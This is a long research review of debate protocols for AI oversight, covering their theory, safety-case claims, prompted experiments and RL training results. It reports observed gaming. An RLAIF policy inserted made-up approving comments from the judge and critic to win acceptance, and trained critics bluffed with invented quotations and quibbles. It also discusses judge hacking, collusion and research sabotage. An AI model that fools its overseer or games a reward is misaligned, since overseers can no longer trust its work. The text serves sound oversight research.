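Prover-estimator debate still splits claims into subclaims, but it replaces the critic with an estimator that doesn't have to find the flaw. The estimator first gives a probability that the original claim is true. The prover then splits the claim, and the estimator gives a probability for each subclaim. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim until it reaches a statement that a person can judge.

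At this last step, the prover's reward is

a × (h − p).

Here p is the estimator's probability that the statement is true, and h is the human judgement, 1 for true and 0 for false. The prover sets a to +1 if it rates the estimate as too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. The estimator's reward is the negative of this amount. Earlier rounds have no human judgement, so the rules replace h with a verdict derived from the estimator's own probabilities for the subclaims. The estimator can therefore lose reward before any person is involved if its probabilities for the subclaims contradict its probability for the whole statement.

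In the earlier example, one of the ten ranges contains a factor. The estimator can state that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim then has a 0.9 probability of being true, while the original claim has a probability of 0. If the prover picks a subclaim at random and bets that 0.9 is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, for an average of zero. Betting that 0.9 is too high also averages zero, so the prover can no longer gain from a flaw that neither side can locate.

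The estimator could use the same probabilities against a correct argument. An honest prover that knows all ten subclaims are true gains 0.1 by betting on any of them. With a thousand subclaims, the estimator could give each a probability of 0.999 and the gain would shrink to 0.001. The protocol therefore has trouble with correct arguments that depend on many parts all being true.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues make this precise with a stability condition. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim's truth value changes with a probability of at most ε, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε, however the changes are coordinated. Suppose a conclusion requires ten subclaims to all be true. Choosing one at random and making it false changes each subclaim with a probability of 0.1 but always overturns the conclusion, so ρ is 10. A conclusion that rests on a majority can be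 much more stable. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, overturning the majority requires changing about a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is about 4 however many studies there are.

Stability is necessary only for an honest prover to win. If every available argument is unstable, the protocol rejects even a correct answer, but a dishonest prover still gains almost nothing on average. The protocol is then safe but less useful. This loss of usefulness may matter a good deal for mathematical proofs and computer programs, where one wrong step can invalidate the result.

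Even for stable arguments, an honest prover can guarantee itself an average payoff of only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. With a ρ of 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096, while the last bet alone can gain or lose up to 1. Training would have to detect this small advantage among much larger random gains and losses. The estimator also needs more compute than the prover. The bound on this extra compute includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion for ten subclaims. The theorem is therefore practical only for arguments that split into a few subclaims at a time.

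A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem. The original definition of stability used conditional probabilities of the subclaims, and the revised one uses each subclaim's overall probability.

### Objecting that an argument is too fragile

The proof for prover-estimator debate fixes the prover's strategy, then constructs an estimator that wins against it. The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits first and the other responds. An estimator that does well against the current prover may need to change when the prover changes. The protection against wrong answers also holds only on average over many questions.

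In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) remove both limitations for the same class of problems. The prover splits its claim into subclaims and states which are true. The critic can object that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, and if the objection is right, the prover loses at once. If the critic does not object, it picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues there.

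Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and the prover states that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of the 66 don't. A critic that picks one of the 66 at random has more than a one in four chance of finding an error. If the prover had stated that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error could overturn the result, and the critic would object that the argument is too sensitive to errors.

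With three levels and a sensitivity of 4, the critic catches a false claim in at least one debate out of 64. Repeating the debate about 190 times raises the chance of catching it to 95 per cent, whereas a full tree with 99 subclaims at every split would have 970,299 end points. Honest play is now a dominant strategy for both sides, and the guarantee holds for each individual question. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable than a Stackelberg equilibrium would.

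The critic has too little computing power to check everything, so it has a reason to be unpredictable. If it always checked the same papers, a prover could put its errors in the others. What the critic checks therefore varies, but the prover still does best by giving the correct answer.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol in this framework can do much better if the only way to find out which of the final statements are false is to consult human judgement. If the sensitivity is ρ at each of d levels, any checker needs a number of human judgements proportional to ρ^d. For the three-level example, a checker with an error rate of 5 per cent needs at least 58. An argument with a thousand essential steps at each level would need about a billion. To avoid needing so many judgements, the critic must have some other way to find the flaw, such as understanding the subject.

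A judge needs to read very little if the critic can always find the flaw. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read from the question and the debate to decide correctly. In its main protocol, the prover writes down the output of every gate in a circuit, a network of simple logical operations that computes the answer. The critic names one gate whose output is wrong, and the judge reads the gate's name, its output and its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, this takes at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, or 23 bits for about a million gates.

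If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must read at least about log₂(n) bits, because a judge that reads ℓ bits can reach at most 2^ℓ different positions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a number of bits proportional to log n is enough for every problem in PSPACE/poly, a version of PSPACE that allows a fixed hint for each question length. These results count only what the judge reads, and the prover may have to write millions of values. They also assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so obfuscation cannot arise.

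### Judges with predictable errors

The rules of all these protocols treat the final judgement as correct, so a judge's mistake about one statement can make the answer to the whole question wrong. In the prime-counting debate, suppose the judge believes that 9 is prime but is right about the other fifteen numbers, and so about 94 per cent of the final statements. The prover that claimed seven primes made its only error at 9, so the critic has no other false statement to challenge and loses every time.

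In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) describes this as debaters steering arguments towards the judge's blind spots, and proposes a jury as a partial remedy. But if the jurors share a bias, a vote can amplify the error instead of correcting it. If each person has a 60 per cent chance of wrongly believing that 9 is prime, a majority of nine gets it wrong 73 per cent of the time, even if they vote independently. Condorcet's theorem works against the jury here because each juror is more likely to be wrong than right about this statement.

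Voudouris, Witte and Akata call exploiting a judge's errors "judge hacking". *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) notes their argument that a judge has to be reliable on the worst claims that debaters can reach, not only on average. An experiment that gives debaters fixed statements to defend tests only average performance, because the debaters can't search for claims that the judge gets wrong.

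*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) separates the human judge, H, from the procedure, M, that determines when to consult people and how to combine their answers. The proofs about debate show that the debaters can reach the answer M would give, but assume that this answer is safe to rely on. If H is noisy, M can consult people more often. If H is consistently wrong about something, the design of M has to compensate, for example by including counterarguments or by training the judges differently.

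### What a safety case would need

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written mainly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, sets out what else would have to be true before a developer could rely on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by producing false results. The argument rests on four claims.

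| Claim | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| The agent has become good at the debate game | Training |
| Good performance in the game implies that the agent is mostly honest | The game and its judge |
| The agent will not become much less honest during deployment | Continued training |
| The deployment setting can tolerate some errors | How people use the agent |

The theorems mainly concern the second claim, and they don't fully establish it because they describe only perfect or nearly perfect play by debaters that meet specific conditions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests a narrower prerequisite by asking whether debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal than consultancy or the answer alone. Honesty may also be insufficient. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) considers debaters that stay honest and follow the rules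 but still disclose information through the debate that they should not.

The first claim requires what Buhl and colleagues call exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the debaters have tried enough strategies during training. If a critic never tries a strong objection, training cannot reward it. The debaters could look evenly matched while both play badly, and collusion is one form of this problem.

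For the third claim, the researchers rely on online training, which continues while the agent is in use. This training has to preserve the ability to criticise as well as honesty. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest, lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then become vulnerable when one starts lying again.

The fourth claim is necessary because training leaves some errors. The theorem for prover-estimator debate, for example, allows wrong answers to a small share of questions. This may be acceptable for research in which one false result does little damage and others can catch it later, but not where a single wrong answer could cause a disaster. The researchers' post about the sketch limits its conclusion to low-stakes settings.

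## Whether debate helps a judge before any training

Researchers can test debate with little compute before they train anything, by prompting models to argue and counting how often a judge reaches the right verdict. The result matters for training because the verdict becomes the reward. If the critique in the average-speed example had changed no votes, the wrong answer would have kept its reward of 0.75, and debate would have been a form of RLAIF that used more compute.

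A test of this kind measures only the reward at the start of training. Prompted debaters haven't yet learned what fools the judge, and Kenton and colleagues expect debaters in training to hack the judge unless the rules restrict them. Critiques could also become more useful during training, since they may add little while the wrong answers are ordinary mistakes but help once training produces answers that fool the judge.

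### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

The first experiments used QuALITY, a set of comprehension questions about long texts. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) used people as both debaters and judges, first in one-turn debates and then in two-turn debates. Neither version significantly improved the judges' accuracy, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues note in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024).

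In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the debaters could read the text but the judge could not. Debate between skilled humans worked better than consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong. Debate did not help when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got debate to work with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for three rounds over a question about a science-fiction story, one for the right answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. For each turn, the researchers sampled 16 arguments and kept the most persuasive. A tool marked any quotation that matched the story, and the researchers told the judge to trust only marked quotations.

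An LLM judge was right 48 per cent of the time with no help, 54 per cent with a consultant and 76 per cent with a debate. Human judges scored 60, 78 and 88 per cent in the same conditions. The consultant argued for the wrong answer in half of its runs, so a judge that always believed it would have scored 50 per cent, only slightly below the LLM judge's 54. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made it less accurate.

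These gains depend on the debaters supplying evidence that the judge lacks. Khan and colleagues point out that without the quotation tool, the dishonest debater could invent a different story. An LLM judge that read the story was right 92.5 per cent of the time. On three tasks with texts hidden from the judge, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also found that reading the text beat debate, and that all but the weakest of four judge models did better with debate than without help.

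Giving the judge a few facts can make it less accurate. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* reports a small experiment with invented worlds. A judge that knew nothing about the world picked the dishonest side in 1.9 per cent of debates, compared with 9.4 per cent when it could check two claims with another model that had a description of the world. Sometimes the checker rejected a true claim over a detail that the description didn't mention. At other times the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest side and then trusted that side more. With twenty checks the judge made no mistakes, though in only 39 debates.

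### Debates in which nothing is hidden

Someone overseeing a much stronger model may have all the evidence and still be unable to assess it. Tests in which the judge sees everything the debaters see are closer to that situation, and their results are weaker.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues ran six such tasks, covering subjects such as maths, logic and science, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters. Debate beat consultancy throughout. But on the five text-only tasks, GPT-3.5 was the only judge that was significantly more accurate with a debate than when it answered alone. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse with debate, probably because it couldn't use the arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse with debate, but it was judging copies of itself, so the debaters were no more capable than the judge.

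Debate looked more useful when a model argued for the answer it had chosen itself. Weak judges believed an unopposed consultant about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued the other side, they rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also somewhat more of the right ones. Overall accuracy on the text-only tasks didn't improve, because the model had chosen the right answer to 84 per cent of the questions, which left few errors to catch.

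In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) ran debates on questions that invite common misconceptions. The judge did better as its general ability rose, but the debaters' success did not change with their general ability.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* looks for a condition that predicts when debate helps. A strong model solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic using the same model decides whether the solution is right and explains why. A weaker judge from the same family then gives its verdict. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added maths problems.

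Their measure is macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", F1 combines precision (how often the verdict is right when the judge gives it) with recall (of the solutions that should get the verdict, the share that do). Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. If 61 per cent of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything is 61 per cent accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

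| Task and models (debater / judge) | Solution alone | Solution and defence (consultancy) | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic, Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
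| Maths, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

In RLAIF, the judge sees only the solution, so debate has to beat the first column of scores. Adding one critique raises the score by between 0.07 and 0.19 in the first four rows and by almost nothing in the rest. Elasky and colleagues count five gains because they compare debate with consultancy. On maths with the gpt-oss models, for example, the judge scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but 0.750 from the solution alone. The defence in consultancy had misled the judge, and a developer who switched from judging the solution alone to debate would have gained nothing.

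On code and logic problems, debate helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Being better at solving the problems was not enough. The larger gpt-oss model solved 68 per cent of the programming problems, compared with 59 per cent for the smaller one, but as a critic it was no better than its judge at classifying solutions as right or wrong.

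The judge also has to check what the critic writes. Among the correct verdicts reviewed, the gpt-oss judge had worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 per cent without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. In all five pairings, the two conditions were either both met or both unmet, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

Where debate helped on code and logic, it lowered the false-positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected about as many correct solutions as before. Rebuttals gave no improvement beyond the first critique.

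Elasky and colleagues have since become more doubtful that judges check anything. On the three pairings they examined, the judge's recall fell sharply when the critic was wrong, from 0.875 to 0.466 for the larger Qwen pair. Some of this drop would occur anyway, because critics tend to be wrong about hard problems. Still, Elasky and colleagues think the judges are mostly endorsing the critic's opinion. If so, the gains depend on the critic trying to be right, and a critic rewarded for winning could get the judge to accept false objections just as easily.

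A reader raised two objections to these results. The first was that macro-F1 favours judges who accept and reject about equally often, and a consultant makes a judge accept more. Elasky and colleagues replied that, for the larger Qwen pair on code, random verdicts with the same acceptance rates would differ in macro-F1 by about 0.01, while the real gap was 0.14. Plain accuracy also rose, by 7.6 points. The second objection was that a critic who is free to agree is a grading aid, not an opponent. Elasky and colleagues accepted this, so their results show the value of a second opinion but not what opposed incentives would add.

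### What the judge already believes

Judges already have opinions on many questions, unlike questions about a story they haven't read. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested people on disputed claims about COVID-19 and the climate. Debate beat consultancy by 10 per cent overall. The improvement was 15.2 per cent among people with mainstream beliefs and 4.7 per cent among sceptics, who started with more mistaken beliefs.

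*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues, used less familiar subjects, such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both a true and a false statement about each subject. The experiment had five versions and 507 human participants in total, who chose between the two statements before and after the session. About half began with a correct general belief about the subject, such as that controlled fusion has been achieved on Earth.

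After a debate, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, a statistically significant gain. In the consultancy group it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. Of the 92 people in the debate group, 38 answered correctly before the debate and 53 after it. With two options, they had started below chance, and 92 people guessing at random would get at least 53 right about one time in eleven. Debate therefore corrected many errors but did not make the judges reliable.

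LLM judges knew most of the answers beforehand, and debate changed their accuracy in both directions:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

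A judge that is already right 85 per cent of the time can gain at most 15 percentage points, while the LLM judge in Khan and colleagues' experiment had 52 points to gain. The two results are closer as a share of the judge's errors, since debate removed 37 per cent of GPT-5.2's errors and 54 per cent of the earlier judge's. The limited room for improvement explains small gains, but not cases where debate makes a judge less accurate.

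Carro and colleagues tentatively attribute the losses to Claude Sonnet 4 being too close in ability to the debater to learn from it, and to small open models such as Gemma being too weak to evaluate its arguments. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues likewise found that debate worked best when the gap in ability between debater and judge was moderate. But GPT-5.2 gained from debate, even though it is a later and generally stronger model than Claude Sonnet 4 and so was presumably even closer to the debater in ability. A model's general ability may not predict how well it judges debates.

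The researchers also instructed LLM judges to hold a right or a wrong general belief. Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whichever belief it had. Its accuracy rose from 91.4 to 93.4 per cent with the right belief and fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent with the wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct, and its accuracy with the wrong belief rose from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent. These figures may partly measure obedience, because the researchers prompted the judges to answer from their assigned perspective but to change their minds if the debate gave strong reasons.

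### Voting and discussion among judges

When Carro and colleagues regrouped their human judges and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. With unweighted votes, it rose from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent. Weighting by confidence helped because the most confident judges were right more often. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61 per cent of all judgements were correct, compared with 75 per cent of those with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Letting people discuss the debate before deciding did not improve accuracy.

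Panels of LLMs showed no comparable gain. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, again with assigned beliefs, the accuracy of a weighted vote rose from 52.5 to 55.3 per cent, but the rise was not significant. Seven copies gained no more from the debate than three. Making three copies agree on an answer lowered accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. In panels of copies, a judge in the minority gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one.

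The exception was a panel of seven judges drawn from five different models. The debate itself didn't help them, but discussing it afterwards raised their accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent, while the accuracy of seven copies of one model fell from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent. Copies share their errors, as Kohli's correlated judges did, so they can correct few of each other's mistakes. The mixed panels also had varied demographic personas, so the different models may not be the only cause of the improvement. The researchers also didn't test a simple vote in a mixed panel.

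### Selecting answers as a rehearsal for training

Best-of-N sampling, which means sampling many answers and keeping the one the judge scores highest, can imitate the pressure of training without changing the model. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* applies this method to both sides of a debate, on programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs.

For each problem, the debater model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker judge scored every exchange by the probability it gave to the solution being right. Suppose a solution ranks r-th from the bottom of the 50. If the researchers draw n solutions at random, with repeats allowed, and keep the best, they pick this one with probability

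(r/50)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/50)ⁿ.

Each solution has a 2 per cent chance of being selected when n = 1, and the top-scoring one has an 18 per cent chance when n = 10. Critiques are selected the same way, except that the process favours those that leave the solution with the lowest score. The outcome of interest is how often the selected solution is correct, which can improve even if the judge's verdicts don't.

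On the programming problems, when the judge saw only the solution, stronger selection raised the judge's approval but lowered the share of correct solutions. This is the pattern of reward hacking, without any training. Adding a critique reversed the decline. On the puzzles, selection by the judge alone raised accuracy by about 20 points. Rebuttals improved results further on code and puzzles but worsened them on proofs. Elasky and colleagues saw no benefit from rebuttals, but they tested ordinary solutions rather than ones selected to win.

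Selecting the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference compared with using typical ones. The benefit came from having a critique at all, and there was no sign that rewarding the critic for winning adds to it. A small effect could have gone unnoticed, because the experiment used only 28 problems and the estimates get noisier as selection gets stricter.

A pair of published critiques shows that a judge can reach the right verdict on bad evidence. Both assessed a program that used a wrong formula for the average number of steps a random walker takes to visit every point of a network. For three points in a line, starting from the middle, the true average is 5, because the walker takes one step to reach an end and then four more on average to reach the other. The formula gives 6. The first critique also calculated 6, took this as a match, and left the judge's score for the program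 at 0.59. The second calculated 4, pointed out the mismatch, and lowered the score to 0. Arcadia Alignment presents the second critique as a successful counterexample, but its arithmetic is also wrong, and the judge accepted it.

Best-of-N also treats each problem separately, so it cannot build up a trick that works on every problem, such as the remarks written as if by the judge that Kenton and colleagues' policy learned to insert. Finding such tricks takes a training run.

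## Training debaters with reinforcement learning

Training a model to win debates might teach it to explain better or to mislead better. The first researchers to train debaters tested this by measuring the judge's accuracy, which should rise if the debaters had learned to explain better and fall if they had learned to mislead. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports a small increase in accuracy, whereas an earlier attempt had found no significant increase.

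### Practice on hidden texts

Like Khan and colleagues, Arnesen and colleagues assigned each debater an answer to a QuALITY question and hid the story from the judge. The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and were first trained to imitate transcripts of debates between people and between copies of GPT-4. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they fine-tuned on human verdicts because the original model agreed with an unopposed consultant 72 per cent of the time.

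In self-play, a debater wrote two alternative speeches at each of its turns, and the debate continued from both. The reward r for a speech was the judge's average confidence in that debater's side at the end. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between outputs, normally records only which output is better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. They trained the model to prefer the first speech with probability

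σ(7 × (r₁ − r₂)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Rewards of 0.7 and 0.5 give a target of 80 per cent, while rewards of 0.51 and 0.5 give 52 per cent, so small differences in reward, which may be noise, have little effect on training.

The debaters' win rate against saved versions from other points in training rose from 31 to 67 per cent, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Consultants trained in a similar way also became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate.

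After training, debaters quoted 96 per cent more words from the story. Consultants quoted less, though the trend was barely significant, and 98 per cent of the material they quoted in their second speech repeated the first. Arnesen and colleagues then tested both with an untrained judge, GPT-4o. Win rates with the two judges correlated at 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, which suggests that the consultants had learned the quirks of one judge.

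Most of the benefit of debate came from showing the judge a case for both answers, and rebuttal added little. The judge was right 68 per cent of the time with a single consultant, 75 per cent with two opposing consultants who had never seen each other's speeches, and 77 per cent with debate. Because the researchers assigned the answers, the experiment could not show whether debate teaches a model to give better ones.

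### One model in two roles

In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the policy chose its own answer to each problem. It was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solved about 66 per cent of the problems on its own. The policy's accuracy started slightly below that and soon passed it.

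One policy writes the solution and then, with a different prompt, the critique. As in the average-speed example, the frozen judge's eight votes give the generator a reward of r and the critic 1 − r. In each role, the policy first writes out reasoning that neither the opponent nor the judge sees. Both roles can lose reward for breaking format rules, and the critic can also lose reward for writing too much.

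Training has to compare each output with others in the same role. If the critic wins three quarters of the votes on average, a typical critique scores 0.75 and a typical solution 0.25. Compared with the overall average of 0.5, the critique would look good and the solution bad, whatever their quality.

Kenton and colleagues train the policy on one randomly chosen turn of each debate. If that turn is the critique, the policy writes one solution and then several critiques of it, so differences in reward come only from the critiques and noise in the judge. If it is the solution, the policy writes several solutions, each followed by one critique.

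### Measuring the judge during training

The researchers used an answer key to follow the judge's quality, but kept it out of the rewards in debate and RLAIF. Their measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth and −1 if every verdict is wrong. Let TP and FN be the numbers of right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and let FP and TN be the numbers of wrong answers that it accepts and rejects. Then

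MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Take an invented set of 100 solutions, 70 of them right, and three states of the judge:

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Average reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Fooled by the generator | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| Fooled by the critic | 21 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 0.21 | 0.34 |

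In the second row, the generator's reward is higher, but right answers earn only 0.09 more than wrong ones on average, compared with 0.6 before. Training therefore gives the generator little incentive to solve problems correctly. The third row shows that MCC also falls when a critic persuades the judge to reject right answers.

### Debate against RLAIF

The main comparison was between debate, RLAIF with the same judge, and RLVR, which served as an approximate upper limit.

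| Training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | 72.6% | 3 |
| Debate | 74.7% | 4 |
| RLVR | 77.3% | 1 |

Debate peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent for RLAIF and 77.3 per cent for RLVR, so it closed about 45 per cent of the gap between them. That share is uncertain because it relies on a single RLVR run. If RLVR's true peak were 75.9 per cent, the lower end of its estimated range, the share would be about two thirds. The researchers put the probability that debate has a higher peak than RLAIF at 99.87 per cent, but note that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

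After accuracy peaked, reward under RLAIF kept rising while accuracy and the judge's MCC fell. Under debate, MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy remained near its peak. This difference matters more than the peak itself because developers with no answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that still works if training runs too long.

Training with debate was also slower. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, to a quarter of its usual value to keep two-player training stable, and they used only half of each batch to train the solutions. This slower pace may explain some of the delay in reward hacking, and a baseline slowed by the same amount would show how much. It is a less obvious explanation for the higher peak.

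The RLAIF policy's habit of writing remarks as if from the judge or the critic had spread to almost every solution by 60 per cent of the way through training. In one late example, the policy was given a puzzle about a secretary who always types the letter on top of a pile. Eight letters have arrived by the time the secretary types the eighth, a ninth is due that day, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The policy assumed that the ninth letter always came first in the afternoon and answered 128. The right answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed the ninth letter before lunch, or it may arrive later in the afternoon. The solution also included made-up approving comments from the judge and from "Bob", the critic's name, though no critic took part, and the real judge accepted the solution. Over the course of training, the judge's written assessments shrank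 from 3,000 words to 500.

The debate generator did not develop these tricks, but it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. In one debate, the generator found a lower bound for a quantity and assumed the quantity could reach it. A critique of about 70 words pointed out that it could not, and the judge checked this and rejected the solution.

Learning to fool the judge also seems to carry over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics. RLVR's reward was much higher on training problems than on new ones, and this gap was smaller for RLAIF and debate. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, the gap widened a lot for RLVR and a little for RLAIF. They suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on every problem, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. If so, training on a few problems where the judge is easy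 to fool could teach a policy to fool it in general.

### Weaker judges and the last word

Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. The RLAIF policy then hacked the judge sooner. Debate with one critique helped, and adding a rebuttal by the generator raised accuracy further, to nearly the same level as ordinary debate with the standard judge.

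Preliminary runs with the standard judge showed no advantage from a rebuttal. Elasky and colleagues had seen little benefit from rebuttals without training, but cautioned that this was not evidence about the value of rebuttals in training. Training may also change how much the judge's strength matters. In one comparison without training, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that macro-F1 with debate varied by no more than 0.014 when the judge's size and prompt changed, but the untrained critics had no practice at exploiting a weak judge.

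The critics trained with the weakened judge mostly bluffed. They invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and wrote in bold type and capitals. Generators used similar tactics in their rebuttals and accused the critic of misrepresenting them. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when there was a rebuttal.

A rebuttal adds information and also takes the last word away from the critic. The experiment does not separate these effects. Letting the critic reply to the rebuttal would help separate them, but it would also give the critic another chance to bluff.

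### When the reward contradicts the instructions

Over the course of training, the critic came to nitpick whichever prompt it had. The default prompt called it an "Honest Broker" whose duty was to the truth, and early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did.

The reward rule explains why. Suppose the policy writes four critiques of a correct solution. Three confirm that the solution is correct, and the judge accepts it in all eight votes, so each receives a reward of zero. The fourth objects that the problem doesn't specify whether its numbers are real or complex, and one of the eight votes goes against the solution. This critique receives 0.125, while the group average is 0.031. Training therefore makes the quibble more likely and the accurate confirmations less likely, even though seven of the eight votes still accept the solution. If the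 reward depended on the majority verdict, all four critiques would receive zero.

In one test, the researchers instructed the generator to hide an error in its solution and give a wrong final answer. At first it followed the instruction, sometimes so clumsily that it wrote in the visible solution that it was "supposed to give a wrong answer". With training, it began to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, and its peak accuracy was similar to that of a generator with the normal prompt. This happened under both RLAIF and debate, but debate again reached a higher peak accuracy and kept the judge more reliable.

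In another test, the critic was prompted to defend wrong solutions and attack correct ones. The critic loses reward for defending a wrong solution but can gain some by inventing an error in a correct one. With the weakened judge, the critic kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge accepted many of them. The generator's accuracy still rose about as much as it did with an ordinary critic.

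Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, because a prompt is easier to override than a goal the model has learned. But it shows that a role's name and instructions are poor predictors of what training will produce. If training rewards honest criticism less than bluffing, an instruction to be honest may have no lasting effect.

They also tried using the answer key to reward the critic. They first trained it on a fixed set of solutions to say whether each was correct, and it learned to do this fairly well. They then rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. The critic could evidently tell right solutions from wrong ones, so the difficulty was convincing the judge. The judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge may have changed its verdict too rarely.

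### Stopping the critic from taking over

In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. A critic that always wins stops the generator from learning, because every solution then receives the same reward.

Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this and gave similar peak accuracy. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, though the generator's accuracy remained stable. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, debate training probably leads to hacking the judge by default. But a short limit prevents the critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

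In a companion post, Kenton and colleagues describe the human role as designing the rules, auditing the results and improving the protocol. This may be harder without an answer key, because a developer could see the critic winning more often but not know whether it was finding more errors or misleading the judge.

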